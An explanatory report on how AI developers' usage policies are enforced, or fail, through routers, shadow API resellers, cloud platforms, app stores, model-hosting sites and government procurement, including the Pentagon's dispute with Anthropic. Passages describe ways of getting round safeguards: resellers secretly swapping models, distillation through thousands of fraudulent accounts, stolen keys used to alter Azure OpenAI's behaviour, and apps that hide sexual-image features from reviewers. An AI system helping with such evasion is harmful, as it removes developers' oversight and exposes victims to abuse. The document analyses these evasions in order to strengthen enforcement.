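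OpenRouter tries to tell the developer which country a request came from, but warns that the location may be wrong. When a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a hashed one that includes any identifier the app attached, according to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*. If the app attached no identifier, all its users share one identity. An app can mark a user as deactivated in OpenRouter's records, but this doesn't block the user's requests.

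Opening an OpenRouter account may take little more than an email address. Customers buy credit in advance, up to $25,000 at a time, and can pay in cryptocurrency. OpenRouter bans them from reselling bare access to models or using false identities to get around limits, but a proxy operator with several email addresses could be hard to catch.

### Sellers who hide their source

Zhang and colleagues began with code published with papers from two 2024 AI conferences. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other code that used the same addresses, and ended up with 17 services used in 187 papers. Individuals who don't clearly identify themselves run 15 of the 17. Four of the services have since closed.

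The researchers tested eight models on each of three services, 24 combinations in all. They used a fingerprinting program, which asks a model set questions and compares its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations (46%), the answers matched a model other than the one advertised. In tests on models of known identity, the program wrongly flagged 3% of those that were correctly labeled, so false positives would explain about one of the 11.

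Six of the 11 mismatches look like deliberate cheating, because the match was a weaker model. These six make up about a quarter of the combinations and involve three of the 17 services. Two of those services appeared to answer requests for GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model. In four other cases the match was a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, a substitution that a seller trying to save money wouldn't make. In the last case, the match was another version of DeepSeek's chat model.

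Passing the test didn't guarantee accurate answers either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on all three services, yet it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through them, compared with 84% through Google. The researchers couldn't establish why.

When a seller secretly substitutes another model, the original developer's safeguards no longer apply. OpenAI, for example, can't monitor or refuse a "GPT-5" request that the seller sends to a different model. When the seller does provide the real model, OpenAI sees the seller's account, and only the anonymous seller might know who the user is.

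### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Some proxy customers are rival AI developers who use proxies for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic and others forbid customers to distil theirs without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach alone, so counting each account's requests wouldn't have revealed much.

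Anthropic looked for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of similar prompts about the same narrow skill. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' ordinary requests. These networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. In some cases, other companies that had seen the same activity on their platforms helped confirm who was responsible.

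Anthropic argues that copying its models is a safety problem because the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that it undermines American limits on chip exports. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from doing this. The campaigns it describes targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, capabilities its customers pay for. It doesn't report any attempt to extract weapons knowledge, although a model that codes well can also help with hacking.

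The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied earlier American accusations, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, has made accusations. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies said these companies got access through developers' own services, cloud providers, routers and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when one blocked them.

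The agencies also said that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, more than three months after it publicly named Moonshot and described its new defences. It also required every platform to keep prompts sent to Fable for 30 days. If the agencies are right, these measures did not keep out a company Anthropic was already watching. The defences may still have reduced the amount taken, but neither Anthropic nor the agencies gave before-and-after figures.

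Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These mistakes don't refute the main accusation, and the agencies may have evidence they can't publish.

The agencies recommended that developers look for unusual activity, share information with cloud providers and routers, and subtly alter their answers to customers they suspect of distillation. Altering answers could hurt innocent customers who, unlike blocked customers, might not know to complain. For example, a university group that sends thousands of similar prompts to test a model might publish results based on deliberately worsened answers.

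In April, the White House official Michael Kratsios had argued that abilities gained through distillation might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Fable 5 episode suggests that detection still needs to improve.

### Stolen access to Azure OpenAI

A thief who uses a customer's key has never agreed to the usage policy, so the developer or cloud provider has to rely on technical blocks and the courts. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected exposed customer credentials from public sources and used them to enter AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The group altered what the services would do and resold access with instructions for making harmful content, including nonconsensual intimate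 images of celebrities.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let the company seize a website that the group relied on. By February 2025, Microsoft had named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States and was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors.

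The seizure seems to have hurt the group. Some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other, and one email, from somebody with a reason to exaggerate, claimed that a proxy had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft gives no figures for stolen access before and after the lawsuit, so it isn't clear how many users found another seller.

The lawsuit had very little effect on legitimate developers, since it targeted particular people and a particular website. But it took months, and it doesn't help the next customer who accidentally publishes a key. Microsoft could bring the case because the group was abusing a service Microsoft ran. OpenAI supplied the models but would ordinarily have had less evidence, since Microsoft doesn't share customers' prompts with it.

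### Rules about countries and owners

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security and, more broadly, "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026). Its customers may not give end users access where its Supported Regions Policy doesn't allow it. OpenRouter's customers must obey each developer's restrictions on countries and organisations, and may not get around them by using virtual private networks to disguise their location.

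Location is easier to check than ownership. A request's internet address gives a rough location unless the sender disguises it, but it doesn't show who owns the company. A Chinese firm's office in Singapore may have a Singaporean address, bank card and phone number, so to identify the owner, a seller has to ask for company records and have someone read them. A cloud provider might do this for a large contract, but doing it for a customer who spends $5 would be expensive.

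These rules also affect people who have no plans to copy a model. Most of the researchers behind the 187 papers that Zhang and colleagues found worked in places such as China, where developers restrict access. Many would presumably have bought directly from OpenAI or Google if they could. They used anonymous sellers instead, which gave them worse evidence and left developers knowing less about who was using their models. The study can't show how many others gave up, so the rules may still reduce total use.

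### The ban on using subscriptions in other companies' tools

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting people use Claude subscriptions to power other companies' agent tools, such as the open-source agent OpenClaw. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that subscribers could still use Claude in these tools if they paid separately.

Anthropic's stated reason was capacity. It had designed its fixed-price monthly subscriptions for people typing questions, while an agent can work all day. The Next Web (2026) estimated that running OpenClaw for a full day would cost $1,000 to $5,000 at API prices, compared with $200 a month for a subscription. Claude's plans have usage limits, so few subscribers could have used that much every day, but heavy users were clearly getting a large discount.

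This supports the view that the ban protected revenue more than safety. Somebody who switched from a subscription to an API key could run the same agent on the same model, with the same risk of it deleting the wrong files, and only the price would differ.

The ban also has a modest safety case. The US agencies reported that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, and advised American companies to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. 凤凰网's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running around the time of the ban. When that many ordinary subscribers run software day and night, a shared subscription is much harder to notice.

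Anthropic then kept changing the arrangements. In June, it announced a separate monthly allowance for agents, then withdrew it about two hours later, according to 凤凰网. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, use through other companies' apps still counted towards subscribers' plan limits. But Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) describes how its author, a developer, signed in through another company's coding tool in July and saw a warning that Anthropic would charge for such use separately. Since 7 October, some plans have included monthly credits for use with an API key.

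Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* now prohibits other developers from putting a Claude login in their apps or sending requests through their users' subscriptions. People may still use their own subscription with an unmodified copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, even when another company hosts it. The policy favours Anthropic's tool over competing ones, which supports the commercial explanation. But it also stops small companies from collecting login details that a thief could steal, and helps Anthropic tell which program is sending requests.

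Limiting subscriptions to a provider's own tools mainly hurts people who prefer other tools and the companies that make them. A writer at Invidious Musings preferred OpenCode's interface to Claude Code's, but couldn't use a Claude subscription with OpenCode. A competing tool now has to be good enough to justify paying API prices.

### Where blocked customers go

Banning a proxy's accounts works only if a new account costs more than it earns before the developer bans it. Suppose an operator spends $20 to set up an account and earns $2 a day from it. If the developer takes 30 days to find the account, the operator makes a $40 profit and opens another. If it takes five days, the operator loses $10. The number of banned accounts is therefore a poor measure of whether the bans are working.

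Stricter checks at sign-up make each account more expensive to obtain. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. But students and new companies have the least paperwork to prove who they are.

Rules for authorised sellers push some abuse elsewhere, since a blocked proxy can use another route. But a proxy that sells the real Claude usually gets it from Anthropic, a cloud provider or a router. The proxy can keep going as long as one of them is easy to fool, so a company that bans an operator may do more good by telling the others than by tightening its own rules.

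People who move to unofficial sellers also risk getting a worse product, because a service that advertises GPT-5 may secretly run GLM-4. A rival lab that trains on those answers learns nothing from OpenAI. The lab would probably notice, since the agencies say that Chinese labs test the quality of the answers they collect, but a student using the same service for a thesis might not.

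## What can app stores and model-hosting sites enforce?

A student looking for an AI tutor will often start in Apple's App Store or Google Play. Both companies choose which apps to list, and Apple promises in its *App Review Guidelines* that experts check every one. An app's maker has to give the reviewers full access, with a demo account if the app needs a login, and keep its servers running while they test. The maker also has to describe any feature it adds later and let reviewers try it. Apple can reject the app, remove it after approval, or expel the maker from its developer programme. Apple and Google also control search and advertising inside their stores and take a cut of what users pay.

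App stores don't see users' conversations with an AI app, and they often don't know which model wrote the answers. An app maker can switch from Claude to an open-weight model without changing the app on users' phones, so reviewers have no update to check.

### The stores' rules on AI

Google Play's *AI-Generated Content* policy covers chatbots and apps that make images or video from a prompt. These apps must prevent content that Google's other policies already restrict, such as content that facilitates child abuse. In its explanation of the policy, Google holds the app's maker responsible for what the app generates, even if the maker bought the model.

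Apple's rules on user-generated content require an app to filter objectionable material, let users report it, and be able to block abusive users. On 16 October 2026, Apple extended these rules to intimate images made or shared without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, according to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*.

Apps also have to tell users when their data goes to an AI company. Sifaoui (2025) reports in *Apple updates App Store rules on data use* that in November 2025 Apple tightened its rules on sharing personal data with other companies. *My App Review Rejection*, a post on Apple's developer forum, reproduces a rejection on these grounds. Apple's reviewers thought the app was sending personal data to another company's AI service without explaining what it sent, naming the recipient and asking permission.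 QAwerk, a company that sells app testing, reports in *Apple App Store AI Data Sharing Guidelines* that Google added a matching rule for Android in July 2026.

A reviewer can check this rule easily, because the app either asks for permission or doesn't. The rule also gives the store some idea of which AI company is involved, although a tutoring app that buys model access through a router might name only the router.

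App stores' rules only partly overlap with model developers' policies. Apple says medical apps should remind users to check with a doctor before making medical decisions. A symptom checker that includes this reminder but has no clinician reviewing its advice can therefore pass Apple's review while breaking Anthropic's policy.

### Counting nudify apps

Nudify apps use AI to turn ordinary photos of real people into fake nude or sexual images. They are a good test of what the stores can enforce because both stores ban them and the ban hurts hardly any honest developers. Google Play's rules, which 9to5Mac quotes, exclude "apps that claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a prank.

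The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), part of the American watchdog group Campaign for Accountability, has repeatedly looked for nudify apps. In January, it reported finding 55 on Google Play and 47 in the App Store (*TTP Report*, 2026). The stores had rated some as suitable for children. According to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* (2026), Apple listed one, DreamFace, for ages nine and up.

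TTP's April investigation found that nearly 40% of the top results for searches such as "nudify" and "undress" could make such images, according to Tech Newsday's *Apple, Google search tools flagged for surfacing “nudify” deepfake apps* (2026). The first App Store result for "deepfake" was an advertisement for a face-swapping app. Apple then removed 15 apps and contacted the makers of six others, according to Shopifreaks' *Apple and Google promoted nudify deepfake apps* (2026).

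By October, the stores had blocked the obvious searches. *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), a report by the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), describes a new test that used four accounts for an invented 13-year-old boy. Each store had two accounts, one with parental controls and one without. TTP searched for 14 terms from each account, from "nudify" to "AI kiss", and tested the first 15 apps from each search on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. Apple blocked five of the terms and Google four. The other terms led to 135 nudify apps, and every account, with or without parental controls, could download dozens of them.

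TTP also reported that the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Those totals are a poor measure of nudification because TTP asked general image editors and video generators to undress a woman, so its list probably includes apps that most people use for something else. The apps in its April report had earned about $122 million. A thirtyfold rise in six months is hard to believe unless the October list added some very large general-purpose apps.

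A reviewer can tell from the listing if an app advertises undressing. But these general-purpose apps, such as video generators, undress people only when a user asks, so the reviewer has to make the forbidden request, as TTP did. A store could easily send a few such requests to every image app at each update and reject the apps that comply, though this wouldn't catch an app that refuses them only during the test.

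### Apps that hide from reviewers

In early November, WIRED and the non-profit AI Forensics exposed a network of apps designed to hide sexual-image generators from app store reviewers. The apps looked like tools for pet portraits, hairstyles or language lessons. Once installed, each app sent a server details such as the user's language and where the user had come from. The server's reply determined whether the app showed the innocent version or a web page for making sexual images. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes WIRED's account, including the finding that one trigger for the hidden page seemed to arrive through an advertisement on Meta's platforms. A reviewer who installs the app directly, without clicking the advertisement, therefore sees only the innocent version.

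林 (2026) reports in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* that researchers traced 444 linked app records through website settings and advertisements. On 11 September, 27 of these apps were still on Google Play and 21 were in the App Store. About nine in ten were gone, but the network had been publishing for around a year, at times dozens of apps a week. Like the proxy operators who open new accounts faster than developers can ban them, it could keep operating despite losing most of what it published.

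Apple said that the apps had followed its rules during review and that their makers then replaced the web content the apps loaded. It removed 19 of the apps after WIRED supplied the network's web domains. Google had removed most of the related apps from its store before WIRED contacted it.

Apple's October changes added rule 2.5.19, which bans apps that hide their purpose during review and reveal a harmful feature after approval. Developers who break it can lose their accounts. Tsai, who develops Mac apps, points out that Apple's announcement describes nudify apps and hidden features as already forbidden. He argues that review can't prevent this kind of deception and that Apple can only punish it afterwards.

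Tsai is right about a reviewer who opens an app once, but AI Forensics found the network without access to the stores' internal records. Apple knows who submitted each app and can examine its code, so it could look for apps that load pages from the same domains. It could also install apps by clicking on their advertisements, as ordinary users do. Neither step would catch every disguised app, but each would make it harder to run hundreds of them.

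Meta could also disrupt the network, because the network's advertisements brought in customers and seem to have unlocked the explicit version. AI Forensics identified more than 84,000 advertisements since January that fitted the network's pattern. Meta says it acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising. Losing the advertisements may have mattered more to this network than losing a store listing, because a pet-portrait app may never show its explicit version to users who don't arrive through an advertisement.

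### The cost of stricter enforcement

An app can keep working after a store removes it. TTP found that nudify apps still worked on its test phones after removal because their servers were still responding. A store that also stopped processing payments would hurt the makers more, but an app that takes payment through a website could keep operating.

Closing developer accounts is a harsher penalty, and mistakes do serious harm. Apple says it closed more than 193,000 accounts for fraud and abuse last year, according to Rechsteiner. If 1% of those closures were wrong, about 1,900 developers would have lost every app they sell.

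Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's App Review, thinks some recent terminations are unfair. Tsai quotes him on the maker of an AI photo app whose termination letter included no app name, date or screenshot. Shoemaker says a separate fraud team used to handle these terminations, but since mid-2026 he has seen App Review issue them itself, apparently without oversight. He is describing Apple's current practice from outside the company. Developers will find it difficult to appeal if they aren't told what they did, and makers of ordinary AI photo tools are now especially likely to receive such a letter by mistake.

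### The threat to remove Grok

Apple had more success with a large company. In January, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual deepfakes on the social network X, which put pressure on Apple and Google to remove both apps. Apple warned xAI that it would remove Grok if the deepfakes continued, according to IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026). xAI added safeguards, and Apple then approved an updated version.

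Apple could change the behaviour of xAI's chatbot without seeing any prompts because xAI had a lot to lose from removal from the App Store. xAI has a famous product under its own name and couldn't have returned disguised as a hairstyle app. The company behind the disguised network had little reason to fear removal. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) identifies it as KeLing Technology Limited of Hong Kong.

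The threat was also broad. If Apple had carried it out, it would have blocked new downloads of Grok's iPhone app even for people with harmless uses, while anyone could still have opened Grok in a web browser. A cloud provider faces the same problem, on a smaller scale, with a router's account.

### What the law asks of stores

In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Californian law covers those who knowingly facilitate or recklessly assist the creation of nonconsensual deepfake pornography, and victims can sue intermediaries. InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026) reports that the letters threatened civil penalties and asked for a response within 28 days. Apple said it had removed three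 of the apps and was closing their makers' accounts.

The letters stressed that both companies had received warnings for almost a year about processing payments for illegal purchases. The warnings matter because words like "knowingly" and "recklessly" depend on what a company knew. A store can plausibly say it didn't know about a disguised app, but it has a much weaker excuse if TTP named the app in a report and the store still collects commission from it. Outside investigators therefore have real influence, but a store may also be legally safer if it doesn't look too hard for such apps itself.

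The EU has banned the systems themselves. Three new provisions in the AI Act have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) summarises the political agreement behind them, which also covers child sexual abuse material. Nobody may sell a system in the EU that is meant to make such images, or one that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The ban also covers deployers, the organisations that use AI systems.

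The requirement for reasonable safety measures applies to the general-purpose video generators that TTP tested, whose makers could otherwise say that nudification was never the purpose. The summary doesn't mention app stores, so the direct duties seem to fall on the systems' suppliers and users. But a European regulator may struggle to collect a fine from an anonymous developer in Hong Kong, and will probably ask the app store for help.

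The ban also fills a gap in Apple's rules. In the EU and Japan, iPhone users can install apps from other marketplaces, and Apple applies only some of its guidelines to those apps. In the April 2026 version, the rule against hidden features applied to them but the rule against pornography didn't. In October, Apple extended its rule against apps that enable human trafficking or child exploitation to apps in other marketplaces. An app that openly offered nudification might still have passed Apple's check for an alternative marketplace, but such an app is now illegal in the EU.

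TTP reports that members of Congress and state lawmakers also want to make stores more responsible for checking users' ages. If stores passed on the results, this could help the makers of companion apps, who need to know which users are teenagers. But age checks would have done little in TTP's test, because the stores already had the boy's age as 13. The weakness was in the age ratings, which both stores base on what developers report about their own apps. If a developer rates a nudify app as suitable for nine-year-olds, a store will let a 13-year-old download it.

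### Why a model is harder to judge than a picture

Hosting sites for open-weight models have a harder job than app stores because they often must decide whether a model is harmful before anyone has built anything with it. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale examine Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for image-generation models.

Their first case is GPT-4chan. In 2022, the YouTuber and machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher further trained GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. A chatbot running the resulting model posted more than 30,000 messages on the board. Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it on the site.

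Hugging Face had no content policy that covered GPT-4chan. Three days later, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the project but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added disclaimers and switched off the interactive demo and one-click deployment. Staff eventually blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", which has some merit because researchers could use GPT-4chan to build better detectors of hate speech.

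GitHub hosts all kinds of software, including code for breaking into systems. Security researchers publish this code so that others can fix the weaknesses, but criminals can run it too. Gorwa and Veale trace how GitHub developed policies for such tools and later had to handle models for making deepfakes. Civitai's problem was more concentrated because its users mostly make images, and many used its tools to create sexual pictures of people who hadn't consented.

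In late 2023, Hugging Face's and GitHub's policies explicitly covered more than a model's outputs and uses, while Civitai's didn't. Civitai has since banned models that depict real people, after pressure from card companies. That rule is easier to apply than a ban on harmful use, because a moderator can often tell from a model's title and sample images that it depicts a real person, without guessing how customers will use it.

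A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it, but has to judge a model by running it and trying prompts, because nobody can tell from a file of model parameters what it will produce. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer to one in 500 test prompts, and a moderator tries 100. The chance of seeing no harmful answer is about 82% (0.998 to the power of 100). A moderator who knows what to look for will do better, but a model adapted to draw one private person may look ordinary to anyone who doesn't know that person's name.

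Models can also contain material that nobody deliberately put there in that form. Gorwa and Veale cite research finding that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data, which suitable prompts can extract. A model may combine facts from many sources into a profile of a living person that never existed as a document. The hosting site may not have a copy of the training data to check.

The law is also uncertain. British terrorism law covers information "likely to be useful" to someone preparing an attack, and Gorwa and Veale think a language model that could rephrase a bomb-making manual would probably meet that standard. If courts treat material a model has memorised as content the site hosts, the site could be liable for not removing the model after a complaint. Few general-purpose models would be completely safe from such complaints. The EU's nudification ban may not settle much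 for these sites either, because it covers AI systems, and the AI Act distinguishes a model on its own from a system. A demo that makes images on request looks much more like a system than a model file does.

### What removal can and can't undo

Delangue first offered to end the GPT-4chan demo but leave the model's files available. A site that runs a model on its own computers can stop answering requests at any time. If it also provides the files, it has no further role in how a copy is used once someone has downloaded it.

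| What a company removes | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| An app, from an app store | New downloads from that store | Installed copies, while the maker's server answers |
| A hosted model, from a cloud or demo page | Every request to that copy | Copies running elsewhere |
| A model's files, from a hosting site | New downloads from that site | All earlier downloads, and copies on other sites |

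A person who downloaded GPT-4chan in its first three days could still be running it. Hugging Face cannot disable that copy, and the person could upload the files again under another name. By late 2023, a peer-to-peer service called Shoggoth Systems was also sharing models. It had no content policy and no known home country, so it might be unclear where to send a complaint.

Removing the files can still reduce harm, because many people who would try a harmful model out of curiosity won't search for another copy or learn how to run one. Fast removal matters more for a model than for a picture, since anyone who downloads the model before it is removed can use it to produce unlimited new material.

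A cloud provider that sells an open-weight model has more control than a hosting site, because it runs the model and is the only company in the chain that can stop serving an abusive customer. For example, if a customer uses Qwen on Amazon Bedrock to write scam messages, it is up to AWS to stop them.

But a customer who is cut off can run the same model elsewhere. A scammer who loses access to Bedrock can download Qwen from Hugging Face and run it on rented machines, even AWS's own if they open a new account. AWS would then be renting out computers rather than handling each prompt, so its Bedrock classifiers wouldn't screen the scam messages. Running a small model this way is easy. The largest open-weight models need many expensive chips, so an abuser who wants one will usually have to buy access from a provider that runs it, which makes a provider's decision to cut them off more effective.

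The operator of a nudify app can make the same move. If the app uses a commercial image model, the model's developer can refuse its requests and close its account. If the operator runs an open-weight image model on a server it controls, no model developer can switch it off, and enforcement falls to the store, the advertising platform, the payment companies and the server provider.

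## What happens when a government rejects the rules or sets its own?

A customer who dislikes a developer's usage policy can usually accept it, negotiate or buy another model. A government can also write its own terms into every contract it signs, order a model off the market, or declare the developer a security risk. The US government tried all of these in 2026, mostly against Anthropic.

### The two uses Anthropic refused to allow

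Contractors have used Claude in federal work since 2024, and Anthropic won its first direct contract with the Defense Department in 2025, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Anthropic can agree on tailored restrictions with government customers. It loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

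In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, describes what followed. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Hegseth publicly directed the department to label the company a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security", and President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using its products. According to Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), neither directive cited a law, and lawyers disagreed about what Hegseth's directive covered.

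Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, the department ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days. It also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic defends the two bans by arguing that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The department's argument is mostly about who should decide. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It argued that officials who answer to the president and the public must make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier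 means no harm.

### Two laws, two courts, opposite results

Hegseth had used two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its court brief, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply chain security law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for now | 8 April: refused to block it |
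| Main ruling | 27 August: struck it down | 25 September: upheld it, 2–1 |
| Latest step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October; no decision by 20 November |

The Washington ruling keeps Claude out of the department's systems. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic. A defence contractor can therefore use Claude to draft its marketing, but not in software it runs for the department.

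Much of the Washington case depended on the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may manipulate a product's design or operation to deny its function. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch" in Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also found Anthropic's motives irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

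This reasoning could apply to any developer. Training is the one kind of enforcement that still works when another company runs the machines, and the majority treated it as part of the danger. If a developer trains its model to refuse some lawful requests, it has arguably manipulated the model to deny a function, whatever those requests are.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she read it as covering only deliberate subversion, not an openly stated contract term. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority didn't hold that the department must exclude every developer with a usage policy, but it left the department free to choose among them, which gives the department a strong bargaining position.

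Anthropic's lawyer had argued in May that if Claude didn't suit the government, it could simply not buy it (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). That would end direct purchases, but Claude would still be inside the products the department's contractors supply. The department could have checked those products one by one and banned Claude only where the restrictions mattered. The majority let it make a "clean break" instead, because tracing each contractor's uses would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. The department, the largest military buyer in the world, had much the same difficulty as Anthropic in finding out where the model was running several contracts away.

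The claim of urgency looks weaker. The department said Claude was too risky to allow Anthropic the usual advance notice, yet required the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. That doesn't suggest officials expected imminent sabotage, although an orderly replacement takes time and pulling a model out of working military systems overnight could be dangerous. The majority held that any mistake over notice was harmless because Anthropic later got the evidence, responded, and lost anyway.

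The two courts also disagree about motive. Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The Washington majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. The majority's explanation fits the department's own ban reasonably well but fits Trump's ban poorly, since a civilian agency that uses Claude to summarise letters has no need for autonomous weapons.

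Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases in eight years is a short record to predict from, but the panel's split makes a rehearing plausible.

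### Palantir in the middle

One of the department's reasons for the designation involved an intermediary, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces. Some of that software ran Claude. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court said it had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Under Secretary Emil Michael took a very different view in his memorandum for Hegseth. He cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and said they raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

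When a developer can't see what its customers' customers type, asking the intermediary is often its only way to check compliance. In this case, the question was treated as evidence that Anthropic couldn't be trusted. Michael's worry has some basis, since Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms let it suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the rules, and a commander would want to know before an operation whether that could happen. But other developers that sell to the military through contractors now have a reason not to ask those contractors about compliance.

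The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's public directive, and showed how little a developer may know about how its model is used. Newsweek reported in November that Palantir's Maven, an AI system that helps find and select targets, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time.

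In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei, asked about the strike, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The deaths are well established, but it is still unclear what caused them and whether Claude contributed at all. The Pentagon hadn't published its findings by 26 November.

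Even full access to the records might not have shown a breach of Anthropic's two bans. If an officer approved the target, the weapon wasn't fully autonomous, however brief the check. A person who approves hundreds of targets a day may add very little judgement to each one, and a contract that only requires a human decision doesn't distinguish that from careful review. Telling them apart would require knowing how long each approval took and how often officers rejected the system's suggestions. Palantir or the Pentagon might have that information, but Anthropic, whose contract contains the rule, apparently doesn't.

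### Procurement terms that run the other way

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, civilian agencies kept buying it. On 27 October, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the US government, announced a 40% discount on Claude for federal agencies (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). But GSA had also spent the year writing rules for companies that sell it AI.

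GSA puts its clause in the contract with the reseller, and the reseller has to get the companies above it in the supply chain to comply. A developer's usage policy passes down that chain, from the developer to the customer.

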